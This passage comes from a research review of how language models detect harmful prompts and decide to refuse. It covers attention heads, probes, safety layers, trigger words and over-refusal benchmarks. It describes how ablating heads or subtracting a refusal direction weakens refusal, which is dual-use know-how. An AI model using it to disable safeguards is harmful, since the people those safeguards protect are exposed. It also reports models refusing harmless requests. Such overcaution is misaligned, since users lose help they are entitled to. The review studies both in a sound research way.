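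Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test the candidate heads by knockout. The selected heads ranged from a relative depth of 0.33 in Llama 3.3 70B to the final layer in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their locations changed with the screening method and the number of prompt pairs. In Llama 3.3 70B, output attribution selected a head in layer 77, while a screen comparing plain prompts with encoded ones selected the head in layer 26. In Llama 3.2 3B, the candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27, the last, when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. This screen is therefore a poor guide to where gates usually are.

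### Early heads that attend to an empty span

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025, *When Thinking Backfires*) found early heads in Qwen3 4B that appear to support refusal while attending to an empty reasoning span in the prompt. The software inserts this span when a user switches off the model's written reasoning. It consists of the usual opening and closing markers with only blank lines between them. The model gave harmful answers to 15% of harmful requests with reasoning off and 23% with it on.

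To find heads connected with this difference, Yan and colleagues recorded where each head attended most strongly as the model produced the first token of its response. They selected heads whose strongest attention moved to the empty span when reasoning was off. Two examples are in layers 6 and 10, at relative depths of 0.17 and 0.29. In the layer 10 head, attention moved from the template word "assistant" to the blank lines. The most influential heads were concentrated in the lower layers.

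Removing the selected heads lowered an internal refusal score more than removing the same number of random heads from each layer. This suggests that the heads help maintain refusal, although the score comes from a probe, not from the model's answers.

Yan and colleagues used only harmful requests to find these heads. The blank lines are there whatever the user asks, so the heads might attend to them equally for harmless requests. Such a head would have a D of about zero but could still affect refusal, for example by copying information about the request that earlier heads had written to the blank lines. However, the difference between refused and answered requests at this position was largest after layer 22. The heads in layers 6 and 10 attend to this position much earlier, so they can't be copying the fully developed refusal signal.

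Training the model on math problems weakened the refusal signal but barely changed where the heads attended. The refusal score at the blank lines fell by 44%, while the share of prompts on which the heads shifted to the empty span fell by only 0.8%.

### Why the lists differ

| Method | What it measures | Models | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, by Chu and colleagues | Extra attention to a harmful word | Six models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Early and middle, no figures |
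| Patching in 2023 | Rise in refusal when a head's output from a harmful prompt replaces its output on a harmless one | Llama 2 7B | 0.16–0.32 |
| Ships, by Zhou and colleagues | Change in next-token probabilities or final activations after removal | Llama 2 7B | 0.06 for the top head |
| Sahara, re-run in *ASGuard* | Change in final activations after removal | Llama 3.1 8B | Early and late, no figures |
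| Ships without general-purpose heads, by Wang and colleagues | The same, excluding heads that also rank high on harmless prompts | Vision-language models | Mostly early, no figures |
| Backward tracing, by Yin and colleagues | Contribution to a mid-layer refusal direction | Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | Mostly 0–0.10 for compromised heads, 0.16–0.39 for safety-aligned heads |
| Interchange and knockout, by Frank | Effect of swapping a head's activation, and dependence of later heads on it | Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 2 2B | 0.42–0.52 |
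| Attention to the empty span, by Yan and colleagues | Shift in strongest attention when reasoning is off | Qwen3 4B | Mostly early, such as 0.17 and 0.29 |

These methods can disagree even if each works as intended. In a hypothetical model, a head in layer 4 attends to "bomb" and writes a signal at the end of the prompt. A head in layer 14 reads that signal and activates several heads in layer 26, which push the output towards refusal. D would select the head in layer 4, and output attribution would select the heads in layer 26. Interchange could select the head in layer 14 or the one in layer 4, depending on which the researcher included among the candidates.

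Removing heads and swapping their activations can also give different results when a model has backup routes to refusal. If two heads carry the same signal and either is enough for a refusal, removing one changes little, so both get a low Ships score. But copying either head's activation from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one could still cause a refusal. The six heads from 2023 fit this pattern, since they could induce refusals but the model still refused without them. Conversely, removing a head that every prompt relies on can disrupt refusal along with everything else, even if the head doesn't respond to harm.

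Much of the evidence for very early heads comes from Llama 2 7B and models derived from it, while Frank's three confirmed gates are in other model families. He did not test Llama 2 7B, so his gates could be deeper because of his method, his prompts or the models he chose.

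## How early harmfulness can be read from a model's activations

Probes can show how many layers it takes before a classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a simpler question than the one addressed by searches for individual heads. Early detection is at least possible if probes succeed in the first few layers, but if they fail there, early heads are unlikely to be passing on a clear signal.

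### What attention and MLPs each add

Weng and colleagues trained and tested their probes on 100 pairs of prompts from JailbreakBench, a test collection that matches each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. For every layer of every model, they trained one probe on the attention updates and another on the MLP updates from 70 of the pairs, then scored both probes on the other 30. They took the updates at the answer boundary in chat models and at the last input token in base models, the raw text predictors that chat models start from.

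To check whether an update added anything that the residual stream did not already hold, Weng and colleagues also trained probes on the stream itself, before and after each update:

separability gain = AUC of the stream after the update − AUC of the stream before it

The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, a single number represents a probe's output for each activation, and A and B are alternative updates to the same stream.

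| Prompt | Stream before | Update A | Stream after A | Update B | Stream after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmful 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUC** | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Update A is half of what the stream already contains. On its own, it ranks the harmful prompt higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so its AUC is 0.89. The stream already had the same AUC, and adding A doesn't change the ranking, so A carries information about harmfulness but adds none to the stream. Update B is a much poorer classifier on its own, with an AUC of 0.67 if ties count as half. But it raises the reading for the one harmful prompt that was too low, and its separability gain is 0.11.

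Weng and colleagues ran both measurements on 18 base models and the 18 chat models made from them. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The attention updates led in AUC in all 36 models, and their lead was largest in the early layers and narrowed with depth. Attention's separability gains were also mostly in early layers, while the MLPs' gains were around zero or slightly below, like those of update A.

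Part of this result follows from how transformers work. In a chat model, the last template token is the same for every prompt, so the residual stream at that position starts out identical and a probe there can do no better than chance. Only attention can bring in information about the request, although an MLP can then make that information easier for a linear probe to read.

The per-layer gains in AUC sum to the final AUC minus the starting value of 0.5. If the AUC has reached 0.95 by layer 6, all later layers together can add at most 0.05, however much they change the signal. Large early gains therefore show where harmful and harmless prompts first separate, but they are weak evidence of where the model finishes processing the user's intent.

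Harmfulness tends to be easiest to read from attention updates in later layers. For a monitoring method, Weng and colleagues selected the strongest run of neighboring attention layers in each of eight chat models. They kept layers whose AUC was within one standard error of the best layer's, then chose the run with the highest total AUC above chance.

| Model | Number of layers | Selected attention layers | Relative depth |
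|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 18–23 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 18–21 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 25–28 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 36–39 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18–19 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64 | 42–48 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 38–39 | 0.97–1.00 |

None of the runs starts in the first third of the network, although the one in Llama 3.1 8B comes close. The rule favors long runs, so it could miss a single early layer that performed just as well.

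### Base models separate the prompts too

The gap in average AUC between attention and MLP updates was wider in chat models, mainly because harmfulness had become harder to read from the MLP updates. Post-training did not systematically raise the average AUC of either kind of update.

A base model with no refusal training separates harmful requests from harmless ones because it learns to predict how text continues. A passage about poisoning a relative continues differently from one about feeding a relative, so to predict well, the model has to represent the topic, and often the purpose and tone. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in all of these. A probe could presumably separate questions about law from questions about football in the same way, so separating harmful prompts from harmless ones doesn't by itself show that the model has a safeguard.

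A detection head could form as a model learns to predict text, and later training could connect it to refusal. The fact that harmfulness can be read from a model's activations is therefore not evidence of a safety mechanism.

One weakness of the comparison is that Weng and colleagues measured base models at the last input token but chat models at the end of the template. If a prompt ends with a word that indicates whether it is harmful, a probe on the base model starts from that word's own vector, while a probe on the chat model depends on attention to carry information about the word to the end of the template. Weng and colleagues repeated the refusal measurement with identical inputs and positions in six pairs of models, but report no such control for the probes.

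Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, also found that probes performed similarly on base and chat models. They trained probes on the last layer of the base and chat versions of three models. All six probes were more than 99% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. On an unfamiliar collection of harmful prompts, accuracy fell to between 33 and 47% for the base models and between 34 and 43% for the chat models.

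### Safety layers in the middle of the network

An influential study from 2024 reached the opposite conclusion about base models and placed detection later. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, put harmful and harmless requests into the same template and recorded the vector at its last position in every layer. They then compared angles between pairs of vectors:

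gap = average of [angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless)]

In Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the gap was almost absent in the first few layers, opened partway through the network, grew quickly and then leveled off. The base versions of the first three models showed no noticeable gap in any layer (Microsoft had not released a base version of Phi-3). Li and colleagues concluded that base models can't distinguish malicious requests from normal ones and that safety training creates the layers that do.

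The probe results contradict the first part of that conclusion, probably because of the choice of measure. An angle depends on the whole vector, while a probe can use only the few directions that matter. Suppose every activation has a shared part of length 10, a part of length 3 that depends on the topic and points in a new direction for each prompt, and a harm part of +0.5 or −0.5. Two harmless prompts are then about 23.4 degrees apart, and a harmless and a harmful prompt about 24.1 degrees. That 0.7-degree gap would barely show on a graph, but a probe that uses only the harm part would separate the prompts perfectly.

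On this reading, harmfulness takes up a small share of the activation in early layers and in base models, and safety training makes that share much larger from the middle layers on. The difference would start in earlier layers and become large in the safety layers.

To find the exact boundaries of the layer range, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 alarming but harmless prompts the model refused. They adjusted the ends of the range until the effect was greatest. In Llama 2 7B, strengthening layers 6 to 14 by 15% raised refusals from 169 to 297. In Phi-3-mini, weakening layers 11 to 15 by 20% lowered refusals from 270 to 149. In relative depth, the range runs from 0.19 to 0.45 in Llama 2 and from 0.35 to 0.48 in Phi-3-mini. Li and colleagues describe these layers as the middle of the network, although the Llama 2 range starts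 well inside the first third.

These layers matter for refusal. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on harmless examples whose answers all opened with an agreeable phrase, the model answered 88% of harmful requests. Freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning cut this to 3%, while freezing other blocks of layers gave no such protection. However, the experiment can't separate detecting harm from responding to it, since damage to either would make the model answer more harmful requests.

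Li and colleagues also plotted how much attention each layer gave to each word. Attention went mainly to words such as "how" and "the" before the safety layers, and to the phrases that carried the meaning after them. This seems to be evidence against early detection heads, though a plot of whole layers can easily hide a few of them.

### A signal that depends on context

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank places detection at layers 15 and 16 of Qwen3 8B (relative depth 0.43 to 0.46), just before the gate head in layer 17. He measured how strongly activations in layer 16 pointed in the direction that separates politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. Prompts containing the same sensitive keyword scored from 6.2 for a question about tourism to 8.2 for an openly political one. A detector that responded only to the keyword would have given them all about the same score.

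The score didn't determine the model's answer, though. Qwen3 8B gave a factual reply to one indirectly political prompt that scored 8.19 but refused an explicitly political one that scored lower, at 7.76. Political sensitivity may also depend more on framing than the harmfulness of a request for bomb-making instructions does, so the layers could be different for ordinary harmful requests.

### Early layers in a mediation study

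Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tested the role of each layer by intervention. They used six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and pairs of prompts that differ in a few keywords, such as a tutorial on making a bomb or a book. While a model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced one component's activation with its activation from the harmless prompt. They then calculated how much closer this brought the model's next-token probabilities, P, to those for the harmless prompt:

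indirect effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(harmful, after the swap) − P(harmless)|

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. If the distance falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative value means the swap moved the output further from the harmless one.

Late MLPs had the clearest positive effects, about 0.15 in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, except in the first layer, where attention had a strongly negative effect in every model. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that the early layers identify the context that makes a prompt harmful and pass this information to the late MLPs.

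The negative effect is weak evidence for that. Swapping the first attention update combines one prompt's token vectors with another's attention output, which could disrupt later layers whatever the prompts were about. Swaps between two harmless prompts would have tested this, but Ganguli and Moraffah don't report any. The first attention layer is also an unlikely place for contextual understanding, because its inputs represent only individual tokens.

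Their results for whole layers raise a further doubt. They describe replacing every hidden state in a layer with its counterpart from the harmless prompt. If the swap were complete, all later layers would run as they did for the harmless prompt, and the output would be identical. Yet they report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one. The intervention must have replaced less than they describe, or the two prompts' tokens were not aligned.

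A less prominent result fits early word detection better. When Ganguli and Moraffah swapped activations at particular positions, swaps in the first quarter of the layers had small positive effects, below 0.05, for tokens in the second and third quarters of the prompt. In late layers, the largest effects came from the final quarter of the prompt. We would expect this pattern if information about the harmful words starts at those words and later moves to the end of the prompt.

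### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can classify prompts correctly without detecting anything about harm. For a companion paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched ordinary ones. The probes classified all 48 correctly at every layer he tested, in nine models. But in Qwen3 8B, probes for food versus technology also scored 100%, and from layer 3 onwards, so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

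A probe on Qwen3 8B can fit any labeling of 48 prompts, even a meaningless one, as long as no prompt's activation is a linear combination of the others. The probe has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation, and 48 prompts impose only 48 conditions on them.

Frank tested whether the probes' success was real or accidental by holding out a whole topic. His sensitive prompts covered Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. He trained a probe on five topics and their matched controls, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. Probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to chance, about 50%. Probes trained on the true labels were 94 to 100% accurate at the best layer in eight models, so they had picked up something that the topics share.

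Those figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Two of the topics also had only one sensitive prompt and one control. Across a fixed band of middle and late layers, average accuracy was 79% in GLM-4 9B and 83% in Phi-4-mini, still well above chance.

Success on held-out topics doesn't imply refusal. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 100% on the test, yet neither flatly refused any of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. They mostly answered with the government's version of events.

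Weng and colleagues avoid the problem of shuffled labels by scoring probes on unseen prompts. In a separate analysis of six models that reason before answering, they trained some probes on shuffled labels and others on the true labels. The shuffled-label probes stayed near chance. The true-label probes stayed above chance throughout the reasoning, though their performance dipped in the middle. But Weng and colleagues split their data by prompt pair, not by type of harm, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts in ways that have little to do with harm.

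Wang and colleagues show that such resemblances can be misleading. On data where probes scored above 98%, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer scored 94 to 98%. On AdvBench, a collection the probes had not been trained on, first-layer probes caught only 23 to 33% of the harmful prompts, middle-layer probes 32 to 46%, and last-layer probes 34 to 43%.

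These low rates slightly overstate the failure because they depend on the cutoff above which a probe labels a prompt harmful. If every score in the new collection is lower, a probe can miss most harmful prompts while still ranking them above harmless ones. This shift would not affect AUC, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether a probe ranks the prompts poorly or its cutoff is too high for the new collection.

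As a shortcut, the probes had largely learned how harmful prompts in these collections are phrased. The researchers had a language model replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent, such as a bomb with bread, but keep the sentence structure. The probes recognized only 8 to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. In tests on two of the collections, the language model also rephrased the sentences, and the rate rose to between 83 and 100%.

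The two prompts in each JailbreakBench pair have similar structures, which guards against this shortcut. But Weng and colleagues do not say that the pairs also match in vocabulary, and a harmful prompt has to differ from its harmless partner in at least some words. Their early probes could therefore be detecting vocabulary alone. A high AUC in layer 3 would then mean that information about words like "poison" has reached the answer boundary by that layer, but it would not show that the model recognizes a harmful request.

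Probes can also miss harmfulness that a model can recognize. When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96% correctly in every collection, including the one on which the probes had failed. The information was available to the models in some form, but the probes had been trained on too narrow a set of examples to detect it.

### Words first, context later

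Most of these results make sense if early layers carry information about words and later layers combine it into a judgment about the request. Early attention carries the prompt's vocabulary to the answer boundary, which is enough for a probe to separate two collections that use different words. This works in base models too, since they also need to track vocabulary. The angle between activations stays almost the same because the difference is still small. The difference grows in the layers where the model draws on context, and safety training enlarges it there.

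Frank's results show part of this sequence in a single model. In Qwen3 8B, probes trained without the Tiananmen or COVID prompts classified them perfectly by layer 3 (relative depth 0.09). For Tibet, accuracy was 63% in layers 6 to 9 and reached 88% by layer 12 (relative depth 0.34). Frank suggests that some topics have more distinctive wording than others, which would explain why probes can classify them so early. The exact layers are uncertain because each topic had only two to eight test prompts. The scores that varied with framing came from layer 16.

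The architecture allows the judgment to form earlier. In "How do I kill a Python process", a head in the first layer could copy "kill" to the position of "process". The MLP there could then mark the combination as harmless, and a head in the second layer could carry the result to the answer boundary. In practice, models seem to need more layers, and how many more varies. The safety layers of Llama 2 7B start at a relative depth of 0.19, and Yin and colleagues found that the heads that most clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same model were at 0.19 to 0.35. In Qwen3 8B, both Frank's signal and the strongest attention probes are between 0.43 and 0.60. A detection head in the first third of one model may therefore be reading a judgment about the whole request, while a head at the same relative depth in another model may be reading little more than individual words.

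## Does refusal follow the words or the request?

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words, so either the request or the wording could cause a refusal. Researchers have tried to separate the two by asking harmless questions in alarming words, asking harmful questions without such words, and changing a single word in a prompt.

### Why researchers suspected keywords

For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones and, for contrast, 200 harmful prompts that are slightly edited versions of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts cover ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, definitions and video games. Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 22%, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways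 to do so. It refused most often when alarming words appeared in a safe setting such as a game or a sport, rejecting 24 of those 25 prompts outright.

Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting. If words like "killing" occur mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model may learn to connect the word itself with refusal. They couldn't check this because the details of Llama 2's training data are not public.

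Their own results show that words can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 fully or partly refused all 200 harmful prompts, compared with 60% of harmless prompts that used much the same words. For GPT-4, the rates were 99.5% and 8%. Llama 2 also seems to have refused some harmless prompts without misreading their words. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to explain killing "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had apparently understood that the question was about a game.

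Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside two models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model to classify *XSTest* sentences as safe or unsafe, then measured how much the attention from the answer to a given word mattered in each layer:

importance = | Σ a(h) · ∂L/∂a(h) |, summed over all heads h

Here a(h) is a head's attention weight on the word, and ∂L/∂a(h) is how much the prediction error L changes with a small change in that weight. Words like "kill" had about the same importance in harmless and harmful sentences, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a shortcut from the word to the classification. But a model that used "kill" equally in both kinds of sentence and then used "person" or "process" to tell them apart would give the same result. The measurement also comes from a classification question, which a model may handle differently from a decision to refuse.

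Another test replaced a random word in ordinary trivia questions with a variable named after a harmful word. Llama 2 7B refused none of the original questions but all of the altered ones, while GPT-4 refused 10% of the altered ones. The test compared the altered questions with the originals, not with versions that used a harmless variable name, so the strange format could account for some of the refusals.

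*XSTest* soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the test's 250 harmless prompts. They built a harder test by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that might still be refused. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, which left 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer versions of a model usually refused fewer harmless prompts than older ones.

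Cui and colleagues argue that over-refusal arises mainly with borderline prompts. One of their examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model might refuse because of the word "shoplifting" or because the answer could also help a shoplifter. High refusal rates on *OR-Bench* are therefore weaker evidence of keyword-triggered refusal than they may seem.

### Harm and trigger words in a two-by-two test

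*XSTest* compares harmful and harmless requests that contain similar words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varies the words as well as the harmfulness. Before looking at any results, Kwon listed trigger words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud. He then sorted prompts from public collections into four groups of 120 and counted how many Qwen2.5-1.5B refused.

| | With trigger words | Without trigger words |
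|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% (AdvBench) | 100% (AdvBench) |
| Harmless | 59% (*XSTest*) | 8% (Alpaca) |

When the words and the request conflicted, refusal followed the request more closely than the words. The model refused every harmful prompt that had no trigger words, but only 59% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Words still seem to have mattered for harmless prompts, which the model refused 51 percentage points more often when they sounded alarming.

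That 51-point difference probably overstates the effect of the trigger words. The alarming harmless prompts are test questions that Röttger and colleagues designed to provoke refusals, while the plain ones are everyday instructions from Alpaca, so the two sets also differ in style and subject. Kwon therefore treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of the words.

The two harmful groups are easier to compare because they come from the same collection. But the model refused every prompt in both, so trigger words might have made it more inclined to refuse without changing any answer. Kwon also fitted a logistic regression to predict refusal, which gave a weight of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for trigger words. The harm weight means little because, when every harmful prompt is refused, a larger weight always fits the data better. Only a limit built into the fitting procedure could have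 stopped it at 5.12.

To avoid the 100% ceiling, Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses harmful requests less consistently. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. He describes the 7-point difference as a small but real effect of the words. With 120 prompts per group, however, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +19 points, so it could be due to chance.

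The harmful prompts "without trigger words" still contained alarming language. Kwon's examples mention destroying a car and insider trading, which his list evidently didn't cover. A harmful request has to name the harm somehow, so the test shows that the model doesn't need particular words such as "bomb" or "kill" to refuse, but not that it would refuse a request with no alarming words at all. Both models are very small, and larger ones could weigh words differently.

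### Changing a single word

Zhang and colleagues edited individual prompts instead of comparing different collections. In the insertion test described earlier, they used 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. They placed the unrelated harm word at the start, in the middle or at the end, and sampled ten answers.

| Model | Refused before | Word at start | Word in middle | Word at end |
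|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | +21 | +12 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | +34 | +21 | +46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | +10 | +8 | +29 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4% | +9 | +7 | +18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | +7 | +4 | +11 |

The changes, given in percentage points, are large, but these prompts made large changes unusually easy to produce. They came from a pool of disguised harmful requests that the researchers had filtered until a classifier based on word counts could hardly tell them from harmless ones. The prompts therefore contained few words that would give them away, and one harm word stood out more than it would in a typical harmful request.

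These figures also compare the edited prompt only with the original, so some of the rise could come from adding any stray word. A later test controlled for this by comparing against neutral words of similar length. The researchers chose ten words, mainly sexual terms and slurs, that ranked very high on their measure of how strongly a word pushes the model towards refusal. They appended these to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusal was 37 points higher than with the neutral words, so at least for such extreme words, the effect isn't just a reaction to an odd prompt.

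It is less clear that the added word leaves the request unchanged. In 98.6% of the refusals in this later test, the model treated the appended word as part of the user's request, so it may have been responding to a request, but not the one the user intended. The same model can often tell that a word doesn't belong. In the insertion test, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat to name the word inserted by accident. On prompts where it named the inserted word with more than 90% probability, a word at the end still raised refusal by 33 points.

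In the replacement test, the researchers instead tried to reduce refusal by replacing one word of a wrongly refused *OR-Bench* prompt with a harmless synonym. They chose the word by deleting each candidate in turn and checking which deletion most reduced an internal signal for refusal. Refusal fell by between 3 points (Llama 3.2 3B) and 28 points (Qwen3.5-4B). These drops therefore show the effect of the most influential word in each prompt, not a typical one. Replacing a word with little influence changed refusal by at most 2 points.

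Replacing a word with a synonym that has no harmful associations can easily change the request slightly. A language model that did not help write the substitutes judged that only 61% of the edited prompts still asked for the same thing, compared with over 80% of prompts where an uninfluential word was changed. On the prompts it accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. A more lenient second judge accepted 79%, and the range was again 2 to 16 points on the prompts both judges accepted. Wording therefore affects refusal even when the request stays the same, but the reported drop of up to 28 points partly reflects changes in meaning.

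### From word pairs to a ranking of the vocabulary

To compare words systematically, Zhang and colleagues needed to separate the effect of a harm word from the effect of the prompt around it. They recorded the residual stream at the answer boundary for every combination of the 96 prompts and 24 word pairs from their attention test, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated

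D(p, w) = activation with the harm word − activation with the neutral word

They then split each difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The average over all combinations is μ. A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, and B(w) is the average for word pair w minus μ. I(p, w) is the remainder, which is specific to that word pair in that prompt. An invented example with two prompts, two word pairs and a single number in place of a vector shows how the split works.

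| | bomb / garden | illegal / compass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | **μ = 5** |

Both harm words have more effect than average in prompt 2, so A is +2. "Illegal" has more effect than average in both prompts, so B is also +2. Adding A and B to μ gives a predicted difference of 9 for "illegal" in prompt 2. The actual difference is 10, so I is +1.

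In the real data, μ points in the direction that harm words share, and the researchers measured other words along it. To check that the direction wasn't specific to the examples, they computed it from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. Unseen harm words shifted the model the same way in 95% of the combinations. Larger shifts came with larger rises in refusal (rank correlation 0.65 after accounting for the prompt and the word). Adding the direction to a model's activations raised refusal in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered refusal.

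The split also shows how much a word's effect depends on its surroundings. At the first of the two boundary positions measured in Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences and the word-specific part for 15%. The remaining 55% varied with the prompt, either for all harm words alike or for particular ones. At the last position before the answer, that share was 63%. These figures cover every change in the activation, including changes that may be unrelated to refusal, but they don't suggest that a harm word has the same effect wherever it appears.

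To rank words, Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refused and averaged the shift along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes ranked highest. "Bomb", the standard example in research on refusal, was at the 97th percentile, behind about 2,000 other words. In a second ranking, using 40 ordinary prompts that the model answered, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile, behind more than 20,000 words. The two rankings agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

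"Bomb" was also unusual among the original 24 harm words because it, "rifle" and "grenade" fitted the common direction least well and affected refusal least. Questions about bombs often come up in history, news and games, which might explain why the word alone is a weak sign of what a user wants. Chu and colleagues base their detection score D on 51 prompt pairs that include a bomb example, so a list of heads that react to such words may leave out what most affects whether this model refuses.

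A word's rank predicted its effect on refusal. The researchers picked 40 words from across the ranking and appended them to new prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Refusal fell by 17 points with words from the bottom 1% and rose by 37 points with words from the top 1%. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation between a word's rank and its effect ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

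Words that describe a style of writing ranked lowest, and the model tended to carry out the request in that style. Words that suggest an educational, professional or fictional purpose made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected them to be reassuring. A word can therefore influence refusal without naming a harm or its absence, and people are poor at predicting which words will.

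### Harmless phrasing can become a trigger

Safety training may explain these odd triggers. Harmful training requests also contain a lot of harmless language, and the model learns to refuse the whole request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call this harmless language a refusal trigger. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally.

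They also had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps all the people, things and actions but changes the wording, level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals largely removed and the Llama 2 7B chat model, both before and after training them to refuse.

| Version of the trigger | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, mixed |
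|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 100% | 71% | 22% | 95% | 67% |
| Level 1 | 3% | 100% | 71% | 17% | 94% | 66% |
| Level 2 | 3% | 100% | 64% | 15% | 92% | 62% |
| Level 3 | 2% | 96% | 45% | 3% | 62% | 32% |

"Refusals only" models were trained only on harmful requests and refusals. For "mixed" models, most of the training signal came from harmless requests with helpful answers. The mixed models still refused about 70% of harmless requests that shared their subject matter with harmful training examples, so the triggers for refusal include much more than forbidden words.

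The paraphrases suggest that exact wording hardly matters here. Level 1 changes the words but keeps the content, and refusal in the trained models fell by at most one point. The large drop came at level 3, which removes much of the content. The models apparently learned to refuse certain subjects and activities, which is broader than refusing particular words but not the same as recognizing a harmful request. Level 3 prompts are also more general and sound less suspicious. Llama 2 refused fewer of them even before the extra training, so resemblance to the training data explains only part of the drop.

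In some of the models, refusal had spread much further. After training with harmless examples from Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which barely resemble harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues instead used just 248 harmless examples based on the triggers, it refused 1% of the math problems, and its refusals of difficult *OR-Bench* prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. However, it also complied with 8% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1%. Harmless examples seem to teach a model to distinguish requests only when they share a subject with the harmful examples and differ in purpose.

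The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on the same 256 safety-related requests but changed the form of the responses. Each response originally opened with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these responses answered 39% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts. When trained without the stock sentence, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second test.

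The model also answered more of the harmless prompts when the reasons were specific. It answered 66% when they referred only to "such a request", and 80% when they named the activity and explained what was wrong with it. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. Because the same short sentence follows every kind of harmful request, a model can probably learn to produce it from whatever those requests have in common, including their vocabulary. To give a specific reason, the model has to attend to what the user is asking for. The results fit this explanation, but they measure how the trained models behave, not which cues they use.

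### The same word in different requests

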